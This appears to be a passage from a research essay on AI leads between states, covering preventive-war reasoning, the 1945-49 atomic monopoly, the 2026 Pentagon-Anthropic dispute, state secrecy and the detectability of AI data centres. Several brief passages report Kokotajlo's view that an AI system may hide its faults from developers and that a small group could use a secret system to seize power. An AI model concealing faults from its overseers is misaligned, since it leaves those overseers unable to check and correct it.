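The claim that a lead could be decisive is hardest to defend when the rival has nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues describe fears that AI could locate a rival's submarines and mobile launchers, or create an impenetrable missile defence. They also cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could defeat such efforts and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. A government would also have to build and deploy the sensors and interceptors. A model can shorten the design work to days, but factories and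 shipyards take much longer, and satellites can observe them.

Cyber operations don't have this problem, since the product is software. But a rival whose best model is a few months behind can use it to find and repair many of the flaws the leader's model would find, and it can take its most important systems off the network.

Barnett and Scher list seven difficulties for an American national project. They treat turning AI capability into a decisive advantage as a separate difficulty from keeping the lead. Others include keeping the technology from terrorists, avoiding war and not losing control of the AI. If a project had an 80 per cent chance of overcoming each difficulty, and the chances were independent, it would overcome all seven about one time in five. They also leave open how the project would achieve decisive superiority.

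The measured leads of a few months are therefore probably too short, and the ways of using them too slow, to bring a state world domination. That would change if AI research became self-sustaining and only one state could exploit it. A smaller advantage, particularly in breaking into networks, is much more plausible and may be enough to tempt a government.

### Why a shrinking lead creates pressure to act

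How much a state has to hurry depends on what it wants to do with the system. Spying can continue for years if the target doesn't notice. Weapons research is useful only once factories have built the weapons, and the lead may be gone by then. Only using the system for further AI research can directly extend the lead, but this takes up chips that the spies and weapons designers also want.

Cyber attacks and coercion are more time-sensitive uses of a lead. The victim of an attack can repair the flaw it exploited, and a rival with a similar model might find and repair the flaw before the attack. Coercion works only while the rival believes it is vulnerable, and making the threat reveals the holder's capability, so the rival starts to prepare.

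Fearon described the general problem in a 1995 article on why rational states go to war. A declining state may prefer to fight now because a rising one can't credibly promise how it will behave once it is stronger.

Two states are in conflict over something worth 1 a year. The leading state would win a war today with probability 0.8, but only 0.5 next year, when its rival has caught up. War would reduce each side's payoff by 0.1 a year from then on. If the leader fights now, it can expect 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 a year. If it waits, the rival might concede everything this year, but from next year on the rival could expect 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 a year from a war, so it would never concede more than 0.6. Over ten years, fighting brings the leader 7, and waiting brings at most 1 + (9 × 0.6) = 6.4.

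If the leader's chance of winning fell only to 0.7, waiting could bring as much as 8.2, and war would make no sense. The danger comes from a sudden, large decline. The losses from war also matter. If they were 0.2 a year instead of 0.1, fighting would bring 6 and waiting up to 7.3. Between nuclear-armed states, the losses would be far higher.

An imagined lead can also have this effect. Rendall and colleagues warn that even unjustified fears of a first strike could make states quick to act in a crisis. They add that two states might both expect to win, one of them because it hadn't discovered that its rival had already broken into its systems.

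### The atomic bomb, 1945 to 1949

The United States was once in something like this position with the atomic bomb, and it used the bomb within weeks of having it. In May 1945 Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, set up the Interim Committee, a group of officials and scientists, to advise on the bomb. On 1 June the committee recommended using it against Japan as soon as possible and without warning, on a war plant surrounded by workers' homes.

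Some of the project's scientists objected. In the Franck Report of 11 June, a group in Chicago proposed demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island in front of observers from many countries. They warned that a surprise attack would start an arms race and make an agreement on control harder to reach. Four senior physicists, including Robert Oppenheimer, considered the idea for the committee and concluded that they could not suggest a demonstration likely to end the war.

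The first atomic bomb test succeeded on 16 July 1945. American aircraft bombed Hiroshima on 6 August and Nagasaki on 9 August. The Soviet Union declared war on Japan between the two attacks, and Japan announced its surrender on 15 August. The bombings killed an estimated 110,000 to 210,000 people by the end of the year.

Historians still disagree about why the United States used the atomic bomb on Japan. President Truman and Stimson said they wanted to avoid an invasion, which the military had planned for November. Gar Alperovitz and others have argued that the bomb was meant to influence Moscow at least as much as Tokyo, and Truman's secretary of state, James Byrnes, did hope it would make the Soviet Union easier to deal with. Many historians think that Truman mainly wanted a quick end to the war and saw the effect on Stalin as a bonus.

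The officials in charge had assumed all along that they would use the atomic bomb if it worked. The project had cost about $2 billion and people were still dying in the war, so opponents of using the bomb had to make the case against it. On 10 August, when the next bomb was about a week from being ready, Truman ordered that nobody drop another without his express authority.

For the next four years the United States was the only country with the bomb, but it gained surprisingly little from this. At a meeting of foreign ministers in London in September 1945, the Soviet minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, joked about whether Byrnes had an atomic bomb in his pocket and made no concessions. Communists took full control of Czechoslovakia in February 1948. That June the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin, and Truman responded by supplying the city by air. He also sent B-29 bombers to Britain. They were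 the type that had bombed Japan, but these were not equipped to carry atomic bombs.

By official figures, the American arsenal held only nine bombs in 1946, thirteen in 1947 and fifty in 1948, and crews stored them as parts that took days to assemble. In May 1949 a committee of officers under General Hubert Harmon examined a plan to drop 133 bombs on seventy Soviet cities. The committee estimated that the attack would kill as many as 2.7 million people and reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent. It did not expect the attack to make the Soviet Union surrender or to stop the Soviet army from advancing into western Europe.

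Some people nevertheless wanted to use the monopoly before it ended. General Leslie Groves, who directed the Manhattan Project, wrote in early 1946 that if the United States were realistic, it would destroy any unfriendly country's capacity to make atomic weapons before that country became a threat. The philosopher Bertrand Russell argued in those years for threatening the Soviet Union with war if it refused international control of the bomb. In October 1948 Winston Churchill said the West would be more likely to get a lasting settlement if it made its demands before the Soviet Union had the bomb.

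The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, built with some help from its spies, on 29 August 1949. The Central Intelligence Agency had thought the most likely date was mid-1953. The loudest American calls for preventive war, meaning an attack to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, came after the test. In August 1950 the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, said publicly that the country should be willing to start a war to compel cooperation for peace, and the State Department disowned the speech. Soon afterwards the air force suspended General Orvil Anderson, the head of its war college, for telling a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet atomic sites in a week if ordered to.

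The US government had already rejected preventive war in April 1950, in a secret strategy review called NSC-68. The review said that an atomic attack probably would not force the Soviet Union to give in, that Soviet armies would probably respond by overrunning much of Europe and Asia, and that many Americans would find a surprise attack morally repugnant. Truman told the country that September that preventive war was "the weapon of dictators".

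This history shows that a state can be the only one with a powerful weapon for years without gaining a decisive strategic advantage. The United States had too few atomic bombs, and the Soviet army in Europe already offset them. It also shows that a government can treat the same weapon very differently in war and in peace. Truman used the bomb against Japan, which he was already fighting, within a month of the first test, but he never used it against the Soviet Union, which he feared more in the long run.

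The American atomic monopoly is a limited guide to what would happen with AI. A shortage of bombs constrained the United States in 1946, whereas an AI model is easy to copy. An atomic bomb also couldn't help design the next one, as an AI system might. Most uses of an AI lead, such as spying or breaking into networks, don't require a president to order the deaths of millions, so the moral objection to preventive war would apply much less. The monopoly is also a single case, involving an elected government and a public tired of war, and nobody can say what Stalin would have done with the same four years.

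### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Truman needed no supplier's permission to use the atomic bomb, but in 2026 the Pentagon had to argue with Anthropic about how it could use the company's models. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the facts of the dispute in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. Anthropic's terms allowed military users to analyse foreign intelligence and even conduct offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. But Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon did with a model and had no technical means of enforcing its terms.

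In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide the model without restrictions. Amodei refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. On 3 March he formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two separate laws.

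The Pentagon argues that a supplier can't have a say in military operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks, wrote that Anthropic might disable or alter its model during a war. He also said the company's leaders had wanted the Pentagon to call them in real time for permission to go beyond the limits. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, agrees with the Pentagon. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), he accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but he objects to the uncertainty created when a critical supplier keeps control over lawful uses.

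The Pentagon also denied wanting to do what Anthropic had prohibited. According to the radio station WFMD, its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in autonomous weapons that work without human involvement. If so, the two sides disagreed less about these uses than about who should decide whether to allow them.

Anthropic replied that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. It also argued that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to stay within the law gave less protection than it seemed to. Amodei said military decisions belonged to the Pentagon, and he repeatedly offered to help it switch to another supplier.

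Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the administration had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism and had denied it a proper hearing. The law at issue concerns the risk that an "adversary" might sabotage a system, and she saw no evidence that Anthropic would. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings nobody can inspect. According to the order from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Michael was still exchanging contract drafts with Amodei the day after Hegseth signed the designation, and wrote that they were "very close". The order also notes that in April White House officials discussed working together on Anthropic's new Mythos model, and that news reports said the National Security Agency had begun to deploy it.

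The appeals court in Washington, however, sided with the government on the second designation. In April it refused to suspend the designation while the case continued, weighing possible financial harm to one company against judicial management of military AI "during an active military conflict", as quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that an overly constrained model might shut down and cause an important operation to fail, according to The Straits Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of AI startup Anthropic*.

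Both rulings can stand because they rest on different laws. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the second law, from 2018, covers the risk that "any person" might manipulate a product, so the majority did not require a hostile motive. The majority found it sufficient that Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior when it trains each new version. It also held that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's opinions on AI safety. Gibbons's statement that the courts found the Pentagon's action unlawful is therefore true only of the California case.

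Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had meant the law to cover deliberate subversion, not the open enforcement of a contract. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), she warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* also suggests that the government could now use the law against other American suppliers whose restrictions get in its way.

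On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The administration opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The second designation remains in force until a court or the Pentagon changes it.

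Lin's explanation and the appeals court's lead to different conclusions about what states want. If Hegseth was punishing a critic, the episode mostly reflects the temper of one administration. If the refused contract term was the real reason, the Pentagon was willing to give up a model it admired rather than accept limits set by a supplier. The threat to use the Defense Production Act fits the second explanation better, since governments have little reason to force a company to supply something they don't want.

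The Pentagon could walk away because, as Hegseth told Amodei, it had many other vendors. A government that wanted a system only one company had built could not do that, so forcing the company to cooperate would be more attractive than excluding it.

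## Secrecy: when hiding a system pays and when it does not

The Pentagon and Anthropic argued openly over publicly known models, but a government that obtained a much stronger system might prefer to keep it secret. Armed forces have faced the same choice with code-breaking, stealth aircraft and submarine tracking, and political scientists have identified some of the conditions under which secrecy is worthwhile.

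### Conceal or reveal

Unlike a new tank, a method of disabling an enemy's missiles may stop working once the enemy hears of it, because the enemy can look for the weakness and repair it. The political scientists Brendan Rittenhouse Green and Austin Long call such a method a clandestine capability. Hiding it preserves surprise and keeps rivals from taking countermeasures. But a hidden capability can't deter an attack or win a concession, because rivals don't know to fear it.

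Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, compare a secret capability with the machine in the film *Dr. Strangelove*, which will destroy all life on earth if anyone attacks the Soviet Union, but which the Soviets haven't yet told anyone about. Announcing a capability without proof may not deter a rival, who can dismiss it as a bluff, and proving it may show the rival which weaknesses to fix.

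Scholars had mostly concluded that states have little reason to reveal capabilities of this kind. Green and Long (2020), in *Conceal or Reveal?*, think this conclusion is too simple for a long peacetime competition. A state is more likely to reveal a capability if it has other ways of doing the same job, and if it doubts that the rival can counter it.

Some simple arithmetic shows why. Suppose a hidden capability is worth V a month more to its owner than the next best method. It would last T months if the owner said nothing, and only D months once the rival knew about it. Revealing it costs V × (T − D), so it pays if the political gain, B, is larger:

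B > V × (T − D)

An owner has more reason to hide a capability if it has no substitute for it, or if a rival could respond quickly and cheaply once it was revealed. For AI, how long the advantage would last in secret matters just as much. Suppose a capability is worth 1 unit a month and would last two years if hidden but three months if revealed. Revealing it would lose 21 units of value. If the rival will have something similar in five months anyway, the loss falls to 2.

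American decisions in the Cold War fit this logic fairly well. According to East German intelligence, the United States developed a programme called CANOPY WING in the early 1980s to disrupt Soviet command systems. Washington kept it secret because the Soviets could easily have fixed the weaknesses it exploited. But when a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, the Reagan administration revealed that it had been listening to Soviet air-defence radio. The administration had other sources, changing procedures would have been expensive for the Soviets, and the recordings exposed Moscow's lies about the shooting.

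A state can also take a middle course by showing what a weapon does while hiding the technical data behind it, as Holmes (2020) notes in *Article Review 145*. In the 1980s the United States let the Soviets learn that its stealth aircraft worked but fed them false information about how. In 1988 the CIA still had no evidence of a Soviet countermeasure. Mahnken, in *Selective Disclosure*, adds that a partial revelation can lead rivals to waste money defending against something they have misunderstood.

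### One AI system, several secrets

An AI system would have many capabilities, and the case for secrecy would differ for each. If the system had found hundreds of flaws in a rival's networks, the rival could repair many of them soon after learning what they were, so the owner would have good reason to hide the list. The rival could not counter the system's ability to do research in the same way. It could only spend more on its own AI, or try to steal or sabotage the system. If it was already doing all it could, learning about this ability would hardly change its behaviour.

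The owner could also show what the system can do without revealing how it works. For example, it might publish a proof of a famous unproven conjecture, which mathematicians could check without learning anything about the model's weights or training.

Even so, a demonstration reveals that such a system is possible. Soviet spies had reported on the atomic bomb for years before August 1945, but Stalin did not give his own bomb programme top priority until two weeks after Hiroshima. A government that doubted that AGI was feasible might react the same way to a sufficiently impressive theorem.

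A leading state may have another reason to disclose its system. In the model in *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a state that is about to gain a decisive advantage tries to convince its rival, which might otherwise start a preventive war, that it won't use the advantage against the rival's sovereignty. The state can make this promise believable by making a sacrifice or limiting its own ability to act, but it can't reassure its rival while denying that the system exists.

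Secrecy also makes a capability harder to use well. Green and Long describe classified war games in which many players don't have clearance for all the secret weapons, so at best the organisers ask them to trust that the weapons exist and will work. One American wargamer called such weapons "magic pixie dust". Holmes warns that a weapon may disappoint in battle if its crews have never practised with it under realistic conditions. A secret AI system that only a few hundred people had used might disappoint for the same reason.

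### Public-key cryptography

GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, made one of the great discoveries in the history of cryptography and hid it for 27 years.

With an ordinary cipher, the sender and receiver need the same secret key, and someone has to deliver it safely beforehand. If 1,000 people want to write to each other privately, they need 499,500 keys, one for each pair. The NSA's *Clifford Cocks, James Ellis, and Malcolm Williamson* records that James Ellis of GCHQ proposed a way round this in 1970. Each person would publish one key for locking messages and keep another secret for unlocking them, so 1,000 people would need only 1,000 pairs of keys.

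The scheme needed a calculation that was easy to do and very hard to undo. Ellis didn't have one, but his colleague Clifford Cocks found one in 1973. A computer can multiply two large prime numbers in an instant, but nobody knows a practical way for an ordinary computer to recover them from the product. Anyone with the product can therefore encrypt a message, but only someone who knows the primes can decrypt it. Malcolm Williamson found a different method in 1974.

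Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, two American researchers, knew nothing of this work, according to the US Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast*. They published the idea in 1976, and three others published a version of Cocks's method a year later. GCHQ acknowledged its work only in December 1997, a few days after Ellis died. According to Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers*, Diffie accepted that GCHQ had discovered the idea independently.

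The secrecy seems to have gained Britain very little. Schneier (1998), in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, notes that the first military device to use public-key cryptography, a secure telephone called the STU-III, dates from the 1980s, long after the academic work. GCHQ and its American partners had the idea to themselves for about six years and, as far as outsiders know, built nothing with it.

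GCHQ reads other people's messages, so it had a reason not to teach the world to encrypt. But its silence could only delay this until somebody else had the same idea. After that the mathematics was no longer worth hiding, yet GCHQ hid it for another 21 years. LinuxSecurity's *GCHQ's Role In Advancing Public Key Cryptography For Online Security* attributes the silence to a wish to conceal how closely GCHQ worked with the NSA. This is thin evidence about motive, though it would explain why GCHQ kept the secret after it was no longer useful.

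AI developers work on the same problems at the same time, so they should expect rivals to rediscover their methods sooner. In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, its first "reasoning" model, and hid the model's working from users, partly to protect its competitive advantage. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model with similar scores on many tests, published the weights and described how it had trained the model. A rival won't rediscover the exact weights of a secret model, but it doesn't need them if it can build a model that does the same work.

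### Software flaws and EternalBlue

The US government regularly has to decide whether to disclose a flaw that one of its agencies has found in widely used software. If the agency tells the manufacturer, the flaw gets fixed for everyone. If it keeps the flaw secret, it can use it to spy on foreign computers, but American computers stay vulnerable too.

Officials make this choice through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose rules the White House published in November 2017. An agency that finds a flaw the public doesn't know about submits it to a secretariat run by the NSA. Other agencies then have five working days to say whether they have an interest in it. A board with members from intelligence, defence, law enforcement and civilian departments, including Commerce and Treasury, decides any disagreement, and an agency that loses can appeal to the National Security Council. The board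 weighs four groups of considerations:

- **Defence:** how many people use the product, how likely others are to find the flaw, how much harm they could do with it, and whether users would install a repair.
- **Intelligence and police work:** how useful the flaw is, and whether the agency has another way to get the same information.
- **Business:** what would happen to the government's relations with industry if people learned that it had known.
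- **Foreign relations:** what would happen to its relations with other countries.

The rules favour disclosure unless there is an overriding reason to keep the flaw, and each year the board reconsiders every flaw it has kept. Some flaws are exempt, such as those covered by agreements with foreign partners or private companies. The government told Congress that it disclosed 39 flaws in the 2023 fiscal year, including ten it had kept after earlier reviews, but it did not say how many it was still keeping.

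The best-known failure of secrecy involves EternalBlue, a tool the NSA used to exploit a flaw in Microsoft Windows. According to the *Washington Post*, the NSA used it for more than five years, and a former employee said it was like "fishing with dynamite". Then a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers obtained it. The NSA warned Microsoft, which released a fix in March 2017, and the group published the tool a month later.

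Many organisations had not installed the patch. In May, an attack called WannaCry, which the American and British governments later blamed on North Korea, used EternalBlue to spread to more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. English hospitals and surgeries cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments. In June, NotPetya, which the two governments blamed on the Russian military, used EternalBlue among other methods. The White House estimated its damage at more than $10 billion.

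The agency met both conditions for secrecy. The tool was exceptionally useful, and a fix would have made it useless against any target that installed the fix. But the calculation at the start of this section omits the harm that follows if a rival obtains the capability itself, and in this case that harm fell mostly on hospitals and companies that had no part in the decision.

Another risk is that somebody else will find the same flaw. In 2017 RAND researchers studied about 200 such flaws and estimated that outsiders find 5.7 per cent of a given stock each year, or about a quarter over five years. Other researchers put the yearly figure at 15 to 20 per cent, which means more than half would be found over five years. AI that is good at finding flaws should raise these rates and so strengthen the case for disclosure.

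A stolen AI model would be harder to deal with than a stolen Windows flaw, because no manufacturer could release a patch. The government could still warn likely victims and help them protect their networks, but doing so might mean admitting what it had lost.

### How secrets get out

The Manhattan Project employed well over 100,000 people, most of whom didn't know what they were making, but it still failed to keep its main secret from the Soviet Union. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist and communist, came to Los Alamos with the British team in 1944. He worked in the theoretical division, so separating the staff into compartments did little to limit what he could learn. By June 1945 he had given Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb was nearly a copy of it. Historians commonly estimate that espionage saved the Soviets a year or two.

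When President Truman told Stalin in July 1945 that the United States had a new weapon of unusual force, Stalin showed little interest because he already knew about the atomic bomb project. Truman had learned the details only that April, after becoming president. As a senator investigating military spending, he had agreed to the war secretary's request not to look into the project.

Silence can also give away a secret. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing work on nuclear fission and that the leading physicists in the field no longer appeared in them. He concluded that they were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin. A modern rival could similarly notice that well-known AI researchers had stopped publishing, or that a laboratory had bought far more chips than its public products needed.

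Using a secret can also expose it. During the Second World War the Allies read German messages sent with the Enigma machine, and in the Mediterranean they often sent a reconnaissance aircraft over a convoy before attacking it, so that the Germans would think the aircraft had found it. Thousands of people kept this secret from the public until the 1970s. This is the best evidence that a large secret project can succeed, although a Soviet agent, John Cairncross, passed decoded messages to Moscow. A government that secretly used an AI system to break into networks or design weapons would need similar cover stories, which would be harder to believe the more capable the system was.

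AI researchers also change jobs and take what they know with them. Leopold Aschenbrenner warns in Situational Awareness that a Chinese laboratory could offer $100 million to someone who knows all the secrets if they agree to move. He thinks laboratories can defend themselves well, because only a few dozen people at each one need to know the details of any one breakthrough. Some trading firms have kept their methods secret for years, even though an employee could explain them to a competitor in an hour.

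### How visible a large AI project would be

Frontier training uses so many chips that a government would struggle to hide the data centers that house them. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* describes OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, which will use about as much electricity as Seattle and had around 3,000 workers in July 2025. The chips there produce so much heat that the cooling equipment has to be outside, where satellites can photograph it. Epoch AI concludes that the site would be much harder to hide than the Manhattan Project.

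Smaller sites are harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, measure them by the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would give the same computing power:

| H100-equivalents | Approximate power | What an observer would see |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with no noticeable cooling outside |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, hard to tell from those on other buildings |
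| 10,000 | 10 MW | A large cooling plant, which satellites can usually identify |
| 100,000 | 100 to 130 MW | A site that would be difficult to disguise |

A state that tried hard might do better than this. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden sites of between 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that the reactors on some aircraft carriers could supply 100,000 H100s, so power needn't be an obstacle. A site connected to the grid would be easier to find, because satellite images show the transmission lines, as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) notes. But it also suggests that inspectors visit aluminium smelters, which use similar amounts of electricity, in case someone has turned one into a data centre.

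Chip sales leave records as well. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. A secret project would probably have bought its chips through ordinary channels at some point, so the seller would have a record even if the buyer was an intelligence agency.

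A hidden site of 100,000 H100-equivalents would be about as large as the one that trained xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025. But Epoch AI projected that the largest training run would need about 2.5 million H100-equivalents by late 2027. A state could therefore hide enough chips to build what was recently a frontier model, or to run one it had stolen, but probably not enough to stay at the frontier by the usual methods. Better training methods would reduce the number of chips it needed.

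Outsiders can learn a lot about a large site. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia had computing power equal to 81,000 H100s in autumn 2026. To work out when each building opened, Epoch's researchers used signs such as blurred fans on the cooling towers, water vapour above them and cars parked outside.

Outside observers cannot photograph the work inside a data centre. The identities of the companies that rent one are sometimes secret too, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. A government would therefore have little need for a secret building. It could train its model in a known commercial data centre alongside ordinary work, and rivals would know how much computing power it had but not what it had built.

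An inspector with a power meter might learn more. During training, thousands of chips alternate between calculating and exchanging results about once a second, so their power use rises and falls in a rhythm. Serving ordinary users produces no such steady rhythm. In simulations reported in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026), a meter on a site's power supply detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs. The only disguise that worked at all still failed 87 per cent of the time over a whole day, and in small experiments it roughly doubled the computing needed in some cases and more than tripled it in others. Nobody has yet tried this on a real data centre. Because someone would first have to attach the meter, the method would be more useful for checking an agreement than for spying.

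### What the law can hide

American law gives the government strong powers over secrets it owns and much weaker ones over secrets that belong to a company.

Classification is the main tool for keeping a system secret. Under Executive Order 13526, issued in 2009, US officials can classify information only if the government owns it, produced it, had it produced or controls it, and if disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security. They can't classify it merely to hide a mistake or avoid embarrassment. A model from a national laboratory would qualify, and so would one that a company built under a suitable government contract. A model that a company built with its own money for its own customers would not qualify, however dangerous, unless the government first gained control of it.

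The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 applies to private inventors. If a defence agency thinks that publishing a patent application would harm national security, the Patent Office must withhold the patent and order the inventor to keep the invention secret. The order lasts a year, but officials can renew it indefinitely, and an inventor who breaks it can go to prison for up to two years. By the Patent Office's count, 6,057 orders were in force at the end of September 2022, up from 5,784 five years earlier. In 1978 the office imposed an order on George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin who had designed an encryption device, and lifted it after a public outcry.

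The Act works through patent applications. An AI company can avoid it by keeping its training methods as trade secrets, as many already do, and nobody needs a patent to use a model's weights. The Act might cover a particular technique or chip design, but not a finished model.

The "born secret" doctrine goes furthest. Under the Atomic Energy Act, first passed in 1946, information about the design of nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, even if that person has never worked for the government. In 1979 the government used the Act to get a temporary court order barring the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. It dropped the case after a newspaper printed a letter with much of the same information, so the Supreme Court never decided whether the doctrine is compatible with free speech.

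The Act covers only nuclear information. If an AI model produced a workable bomb design, the design would be secret under the Act, but this wouldn't make every powerful model secret. Congress would have to pass a new law to do that, and the law would have to define what is secret by what a model can do, which developers often learn only after building it. Much of the underlying research is already public, and many of the people who understand it live in other countries.

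A government that wanted to hide a company's model would need the company's consent, a contract or a takeover. Export-control law can restrict who receives a model, as the government showed in June 2026, but it doesn't stop a company from telling the public that the model exists.

### The argument over secret training

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads a forecasting group, argues against secrecy in the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. He guesses that a frontier capability usually exists for three to nine months before its announcement. He expects the leaders of an AGI project to wait longer, because they will fear a public backlash, faster competitors and a government shutdown. In the meantime, he expects them to use the AI to build even stronger AI.

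During that time, he writes, only a few dozen people would be responsible for checking whether the AI was trustworthy. A similarly small group of executives and officials would decide which warnings to take seriously. They would hesitate to consult outside experts because any of them might leak. Some faults make an AI system hide them from its developers, and Kokotajlo thinks even one such fault could be catastrophic in a system more capable than the people checking it. He therefore calls secret training unsafe.

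He calls it unethical because, if it succeeded, the same small group would control a superhuman system that nobody else knew about. They could use it to take over the government, or for something less dramatic, such as finding out how to avoid a trial for the risks they had taken.

Kokotajlo used to think that openness would make the race worse. He changed his mind because he expects rivals to race as hard as they can anyway, and he expects China to learn through spying whatever the American public would be told. He compares this with the Manhattan Project, which he says was hidden from Congress but not from Stalin. That slightly overstates the secrecy, because officials briefed a few congressional leaders in 1944 to get the money approved, but most members voted for it without knowing what it was for.

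He wants companies to publish their internal models' test scores and a written case for why those models are safe, and to let employees criticise that case openly, but he doesn't want them to publish the weights. He would also let at least ten thousand outside researchers query the models under close monitoring. He thinks this would put ten to a thousand times as much brainpower into finding faults.

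Aschenbrenner starts from the opposite danger, theft. If China stole an AI that could do AI research just before progress took off, he writes, the United States would lose its lead and both countries would skip safety work in the rush. A lead of one or two years would leave time for caution that a lead of one or two months would not. He cites a security expert who estimates that China, if it made the theft its top priority, could probably steal the weights even from a company that had made an all-out effort to protect them. The expert thinks only something like a government project could reduce the chance to below 10 per cent. Aschenbrenner's proposed measures include data centres with no connection to outside networks, offices built for classified work, and constant monitoring of staff. He accepts slower research as a result, since he thinks moving at 90 per cent of full speed is better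 than losing everything to theft.

He also has a good historical example. In 1940 Enrico Fermi's measurements suggested that graphite could serve in a nuclear reactor, and the physicist Leo Szilard persuaded him not to publish them. German scientists, relying on a faulty measurement of their own, turned to heavy water, which was scarce. Germany's project failed for other reasons too, but keeping this particular result secret probably helped.

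The two men agree about more than their titles suggest. Both want to protect the weights, and little in Aschenbrenner's argument requires hiding what a system can do. A government could guard the weights and training methods closely while publishing test scores and safety arguments. Their positions conflict over outside access. Ten thousand researchers can't query a model on an isolated network, and if they were given access, a spy among them could use its answers to train a rival model.

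Kokotajlo's case depends heavily on his claim that China would find out anyway. The visibility of data centres and the record of atomic espionage suggest that China would learn that a large project exists, but they are weaker evidence that it would learn what the newest model can do. If a rival is uncertain, an announcement might make it hurry, though race models differ on when this happens. Aschenbrenner's evidence has a similar gap. In June 2024 he predicted that American laboratories would leak key breakthroughs to China within one or two years. Chinese models have stayed within months of American ones since then, but published research and China's own work could explain this as well as theft could.

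### Outside review inside a secret project

A classified project could still let in some independent critics. Hastings-Woodhouse interviewed experts and drew up safeguards for a government AGI project, without taking a position on whether one should exist. She proposes that Congress give a board of technical experts the legal power to approve or block major decisions, such as training a new model or giving an existing one more access. Separate teams would audit the project and estimate the risk of catastrophe at each stage.

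Technical staff would have to report to the board regularly, after each set increase in computing power, and whenever a model showed an ability on an agreed list. Staff who disagreed with their managers could use a formal dissent procedure, in which a representative would argue their case so that they could stay anonymous. She would also extend whistleblower protection to people who reasonably believe that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely.

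For emergencies, she points to CRITIC, the system that American agencies use to send urgent warnings to the president. In its first year, it cut the average delay from nine and a half hours to less than an hour. But speed only helps if the recipient is willing to hear the warning. Kokotajlo expects a president who is in on the secret to regard a whistleblower as a traitor, and a board whose members owe their access to the project might be slow to challenge it.

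Nuclear weapons design offers a partial answer to that problem. The Los Alamos and Livermore laboratories review each other's designs under full classification, and each has its own experts and reputation to defend. A government could similarly have a second laboratory, with its own budget and its own copy of the model, look for faults in its AI. The second laboratory would be another site to protect from theft. The public would also still be left out, so the arrangement would address Kokotajlo's worry about safety more than his worry about power.

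## Restricted release: the United States orders of June and July 2026

In 2026 the US government restricted several frontier models that private companies had built. The public already knew these models existed, so the disputes were about who could use them and who had the right to decide.

### Claude Mythos Preview

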